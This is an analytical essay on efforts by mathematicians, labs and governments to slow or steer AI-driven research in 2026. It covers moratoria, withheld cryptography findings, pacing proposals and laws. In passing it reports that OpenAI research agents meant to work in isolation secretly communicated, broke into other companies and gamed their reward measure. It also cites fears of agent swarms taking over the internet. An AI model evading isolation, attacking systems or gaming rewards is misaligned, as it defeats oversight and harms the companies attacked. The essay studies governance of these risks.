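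Suppose a compound cures patients in trials and nobody can explain how. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use it, as doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without understanding how it worked. Researchers would label the finding as verified but not yet understood when they published it, and anyone who relied on it in a later paper would have to include that label. Funders would pay people to explain such findings, starting with those that would do the most damage if they failed.

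These labels would have been useful in October. OpenAI's proof about polynomial equations depends on two other new results from the same release, and readers would want to know whether anyone understood them. Heidari and Mohseni class such results as verified but not understood until mathematicians can explain and extend them.

The test allows more automation than its title suggests, and most of the antibiotic project could run at the speed of the machines. But Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent on explaining a drug that works isn't available for finding the next one. They would suspend the requirement for understanding in exceptional emergencies, after a democratic decision.

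The second part of the test is easier to satisfy on paper than in practice, because a researcher could accept the agents' first suggestion fifty times in a row and sincerely give good reasons each time. Heidari and Mohseni argue that this matters even if the suggestions are good. We would still hold an election if an AI system could predict it perfectly, they say, because the result gets its authority from people deliberating and voting. That is a good reason to keep people responsible, but it doesn't establish whether the fifty choices were really the researcher's.

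Competition is a bigger problem for the test. A company looking for the same antibiotic could skip the student's training and most of the interpretation, and might patent it first. A careful team competing with that company is in much the same position as the lab that waits while its rival rushes. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that companies aren't bound by scientific norms in the same way, and that following their own recommendations is "not sufficient" to keep research under human direction.

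### Mathematicians who don't own theorems

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of MIT's mathematics department, finished *Mathematics of the Future* the day before OpenAI's October release. They start by conceding that mathematicians are unlikely to stop AI research or even slow it down much. "There is no button to opt out," they write. But they think mathematicians can influence the process, and they welcome AGMAI as one way to do so. They accept that an economic process sets the speed of AI research, and ask what mathematicians can still change about their own profession.

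Etingof and Gerovitch mainly object to the competition to prove theorems first, which they call ownership culture. It makes less sense if AI does most of the work. They would hire people for their knowledge, judgement and ability to communicate, and would assess these through talks, interviews and long conversations. A theorem proved with a lot of help from AI would count as much as one proved without it. A doctoral thesis wouldn't have to contain the first proof of anything, and students would take more oral exams.

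They also describe a small research lab in which people think before they consult AI. The group discusses a problem while students take notes, and the faculty leader then asks an AI system to respond to the notes. Students check different parts of the response, the group discusses what they find, and everyone revises a shared document. The lab would judge its success partly by how much its members had learned. Heidari and Mohseni would probably approve, because people choose the question and practise checking the answer.

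Conversations are much harder to fake than publication lists, but they take a lot of time. A department that spent two hours talking to each of 300 applicants would need 600 hours. In practice it would make a shortlist first, probably from papers and recommendation letters, and the old incentives would remain at that stage. Etingof and Gerovitch want letters to be based on substantial personal contact, which could also favour applicants who already know the right people. The Harvard report warns that its own changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

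### Protecting a profession or steering research?

Many of these proposals would leave the labs' research as it is and give mathematicians something to do alongside it. In June, the mathematician David Bachman made a related objection in *The Leiden Declaration*. He thinks the declaration describes mathematicians' values well but that its recommendations mostly protect their culture. For example, a paper normally cites the results it uses directly, but not the results those depended on. As AI-generated proofs build on one another, human names will disappear from the references even if every company cites its sources properly. He would rather mathematicians developed new forms of recognition than tried to keep the old ones.

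The New York Times put it more harshly, asking three of the declaration's authors whether people might see them as "circling the wagons" to save an outdated profession. The blog Silicon Reckoner quotes the question in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics* and responds that the companies care about mathematics mainly because it is useful for training AI. Both the declaration's authors and the companies may have the motives they are suspected of.

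A better reply is that people can't steer research they don't understand. Etingof and Gerovitch compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town keeps trained because it can't train one during a fire. Heidari and Mohseni similarly argue that a society without such expertise couldn't notice or correct its mistakes. The Yang–Mills proof is a small example. OpenAI's formal theorem passed the computer check, but it took five physicists to see that the theorem was too weak to support the announcement.

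This reply justifies keeping experts, but experts who can spot a problem may still be unable to do anything about it. We can tell the two aims apart by asking whether a proposal would change what AI systems work on even if it saved no academic jobs. Public computing centres could do that, because people outside the companies would choose some of the problems. So could an end to testing open problems on private models. New rules for theses and job applications would mostly change what mathematicians do, although labs might eventually lose interest in famous theorems if the profession stopped rewarding first proofs. Departments can adopt the new rules themselves, but they would need governments to pay for the computing centres and companies to give up the tests.

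## Attempts by companies and governments to slow or withhold research

Under the economic-process model, some restraint is possible but should fail when rivals gain from breaking it. We can test this on cases where scientists, companies or governments held back work they could have done. Two of the best known come from biology.

### Moratoria in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics and those that would put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, such as sealed laboratories and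 weakened bacteria. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.

No breach of the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ever came to light, but hardly anyone was yet making money from the technique. Stanford applied in November 1974 for a patent that eventually earned about $250 million, but Genentech, which first made human insulin this way, wasn't founded until 1976. Compliance got worse once labs were racing each other. In early 1977, a San Francisco team competing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the result and repeated the work with approved material, and the public found out months later.

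Restraint has lasted longer for heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations can inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other team's attempt became public in the seven years after his announcement.

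| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Heritable gene editing, since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have broken it? | A small number of laboratories, mostly with public funding | A fertility clinic in any country, with help from skilled gene editors |
| What were the commercial stakes? | Low, since nobody yet sold anything made this way | Low so far, since parents can avoid most of the same diseases by having embryos screened |
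| How could others find out? | From papers, funders and colleagues | From a birth, if somebody revealed it |
| How long did restraint last? | About seven months, until a planned conference replaced it with rules | At least ten years, with one known breach |

Neither case is strong evidence against the economic-process model, because a rival had little to gain in either. Barnett and colleagues think substitutes made it possible to restrict nuclear power, and embryo screening is a similar kind of substitute.

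A frontier lab that stopped its research for seven months would risk far more. It could still sell its old models, but customers might leave for better ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $40 billion in seven months. The lab would also have trouble finding out whether its rivals had stopped, since a training run doesn't produce public evidence such as a published paper.

### Findings that two labs kept back

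On 2 December 2026 three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now used to keep online data private. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

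Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement, writing that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. After a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets, the companies and the government also coordinated their public statements, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

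Two close competitors each had a major result, and neither published the details. Under the economic-process model, labs should release results once doing so is profitable or a rival is close. Here the rival already had something similar, so this case counts against the model, at least for now. But the labs gave up little by withholding the details. Publishing would have endangered their own systems and customers and angered the government, and they got credit for the discoveries anyway.

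The tool model predicts that labs will hold back results they think harmful, and Anthropic's earlier behaviour also fits this. In July it published attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use.

The December case is also evidence that when one lab holds back research, another can take its place. If Anthropic had decided never to test its models on cryptography, OpenAI would still have had a discovery to report. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the labs found the same weaknesses and how far apart the discoveries were, neither of which the labs have disclosed. If the discoveries were a week apart, one lab's refusal to look would have achieved almost nothing.

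To justify continuing their research, the labs cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They add that there are also labs outside the United States. The argument has some merit, because cryptographers normally learn which systems to trust by trying to break them. On this reasoning, the two companies agreed to withhold the findings but not to slow the research that produced them.

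The companies only need to keep the weaknesses secret until people have switched to newer standards, which aren't affected. Both companies have moved up their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). If most other organisations need three years, withholding the weaknesses will have protected nearly everyone if outsiders take four years to find them, but mainly the organisations that hurried if outsiders take six months. The announcement itself may lead outsiders to find them sooner, since it is true and even a false rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes.

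The Rupture Brief raises a different concern, that two labs and a few officials now hold private knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails. In this case, a very small group of people is clearly directing the research.

### Asking everyone to slow down

A lab that slows its AI research can lose customers to its rivals. Lab employees tried to address this in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter they published on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that all 1,134 people who had signed by the end of the first day, including Dario Amodei, worked at companies building frontier models. As Nolan explains, the signatories asked for the means to slow down but did not yet ask for a slowdown.

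OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's view that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. That statement doesn't commit OpenAI to anything until it decides that the point has come.

OpenAI had made a stronger promise years earlier in its charter, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes. The charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic.

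In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slowing down now because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies in July. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that "even an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

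His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second would be legally difficult and need government support.

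Other leaders liked the idea. The day before the essay came out, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

Karpf agrees that competition makes the risks worse, but he doesn't want the industry to police itself, least of all under the guidance of the man whose company is winning the race. He thinks technology develops where there is money to be made, and that regulation can change where that is. His account of the present is close to the economic-process model, but in his view governments can still steer technology.

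On 18 September, within a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which gave the labs a new reason to be careful about agreeing on anything. The subscribers allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Antitrust law is partly meant to stop companies from jointly giving customers less than competition would, and a slower supply of better models could look like that.

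Under US law, the subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, because similar public statements by competitors aren't enough. The suit could still discourage labs from discussing the details a slowdown would need, such as who stops, for how long, and who checks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

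Slowing research faces practical obstacles as well as legal ones. Altman has explained to OpenAI's employees three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that the company will struggle to get every lab to agree on one. A limit on model capability, for example, requires labs to measure capability in the same way. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions, so a lab that wanted to avoid such a limit would have many grounds to dispute the measurements.

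### Has any lab slowed down?

During its pause in training after the July break-in, OpenAI moved resources to safety work (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) that for two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the newest models it meant to release. By 19 August it had resumed part of this work, but its largest planned run was still on hold. Altman expected the delay to affect later releases but not the next one.

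OpenAI also started monitoring its training runs more closely, which it estimated would require extra computing equal to about 20% of the computing being monitored. This may be better evidence of restraint than a two-week pause, because OpenAI has to keep using computing for monitoring while its rivals use all of theirs for progress. Yicai reports that some readers of the announcement were sceptical and pointed out that outsiders can't distinguish a pause for safety from one caused by a training run that went badly.

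The pause came at an awkward time for OpenAI, whose revenue had grown by 18% from the first quarter to the second while Anthropic's had more than doubled. Some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model widely but would at first limit the model's strongest computer security abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

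In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but describes several steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic used the time to move people to security work and fixed over 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had also delayed the full use of one frontier model inside the company.

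Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning he announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but there was no clear sign that investors penalized the company for the delay.

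Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure on labs to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to driving through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

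Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the waiting periods into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Each delay equals only two or three waits, even though a lab would wait after every important AI model, because researchers keep working with the previous AI model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse. The exact numbers depend on a speculative forecasting model, but this explanation doesn't. The 126-day delay is also well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

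Two labs say they have paused particular kinds of training, but nobody has yet measured a fall in either lab's overall pace. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, before the postponed training would have started, and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Even if a lab stopped completely for six weeks, working at twice its old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year would give it as much progress as it used to make in 92. The first real evidence will be how quickly Anthropic's next few models improve compared with OpenAI's and Google's.

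Amodei argues that competition could spread restraint, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When somebody takes a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this plausible but replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that this makes everyone else race too.

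If Amodei is right, the economic-process model has to include competition for staff as well as customers. But practices that attract staff without slowing a lab down should spread most easily, so whether OpenAI or Google copies the 14-day wait, which does slow a lab down, would be a better test than whether they copy a new safety report.

### Proposals and binding rules

Amodei wants Congress to turn his proposals into law. They include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and rules for the pace of all frontier AI development. Such a law would solve the problem of rivals who don't wait, at least among American labs.

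Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September, which Reason describes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development.

A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was far milder. It would have let the government block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, which Anthropic blamed on imprecise wording. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further. Public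 criticism may have influenced the company's position, or the company may have intended this all along.

States have gone further than Congress. The sponsors of three state laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) that the agents' recent behaviour should be "a warning shot to us all". *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe what such laws require.

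| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Statement by employees | None directly |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary company policy | A short delay at one lab |
| Amodei's outline for a law | Proposal | Would make all large US labs wait |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill before Congress | Would pause advanced development |
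| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No limit; requires safety plans and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No limit; requires safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | No limit; requires yearly independent audits from 2028 |

None of the binding rules limits how fast a lab may do research. A first violation of New York's law can cost up to $1 million, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter. That is far too little to make the labs in the two-lab game wait.

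The reporting rules could still help indirectly, because each lab can learn something about its rivals' work from audits and incident reports. The rules would be more useful for pacing if they also covered when a lab starts training a new model and when it starts using that model for research.

### Governments that want to go faster

The US government would have to enforce any limit on American labs, but it is also trying to speed up AI research. In November 2025, President Trump set up the Genesis Mission for the national laboratories by executive order. It aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. China's State Council likewise put science first among the fields to transform in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025.

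On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies agreed on a White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. The promises are voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making them legally binding. Trump also backed building more data centres at the same event, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as telling companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

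Trump has since said that guardrails are acceptable if they don't leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). Governments are in much the same position as labs, because each one's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

Amodei also gives competition with authoritarian states as a reason not to pause. He would rather slow China down by keeping export limits on advanced chips. If the limits put Chinese labs a year behind American ones instead of a few months, American labs could pause together for longer without losing their lead. The limits also give China more reason to make its own chips, so the extra time might not last.

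The two governments have taken one small step together by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced it around a state visit in September, and Amodei welcomes it. The hotline doesn't let either government verify that anyone has slowed down, but sharing reports of accidents may make it easier for them to agree on inspections later.

### People set the goals and agents choose the means

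Even at a slower pace, people couldn't approve every step that thousands of research agents take. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) asks what rules such agents should work under instead. He starts with the July break-in. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 joined the attack. He argues that making each agent safer wouldn't be enough, because a group's behavior also depends on its rules. His ideas for better rules come from research on human institutions, such as Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources.

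Grant committees usually judge a problem, a method and an applicant together. Törnberg would separate these decisions. Institutions that people govern would choose the goals, decide which risks are acceptable and provide the money. Agents would develop their own hypotheses, compete or cooperate as they liked, and earn rewards for independently confirmed progress. For example, a health ministry could offer $50 million for progress towards a cheaper malaria vaccine and look at the agents' plans only to enforce its safety limits.

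Several of his other principles concern checking. Agents can write papers much faster than anyone can review them, so operators would have to earn the right to submit by reviewing other people's papers. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator would have to supply 300 adequate reviews before submitting 100 papers. The reviewers of a paper should come from different operators and, if possible, use different models, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. An identifiable person or organisation would be responsible for what each agent does.

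Törnberg acknowledges that this could go wrong in several ways. Operators might produce superficial reviews or trade favourable ones. Reviewers who gain authority through past performance might keep newcomers out. Agents that earn rewards for measurable progress might neglect unexpected discoveries, or pursue the measure at the expense of the goal, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Törnberg therefore wants to test the rules by giving identical groups of agents the same tasks and varying the rules. This would be much easier than comparing human institutions, which differ in their members and history as well as their rules. The experiments could show whether agents stick to the goals people set, but not whether those goals are right or whether the right people set them. The principles are still untested. Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, a non-profit journal for research agents that follows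 five of the seven principles, but he presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it.

The proposal would do less to restrain competition between labs. In October OpenAI chose its own problems, paid for its own compute and published on its own page, so it didn't need a journal's approval or government money. A public fund of $1 billion would be about 0.1% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on compute. Governments could make access to public data and laboratories depend on following the rules, but while this would greatly affect a lab that wants to test new drugs, it would have very little effect on one that wants to improve its own models.
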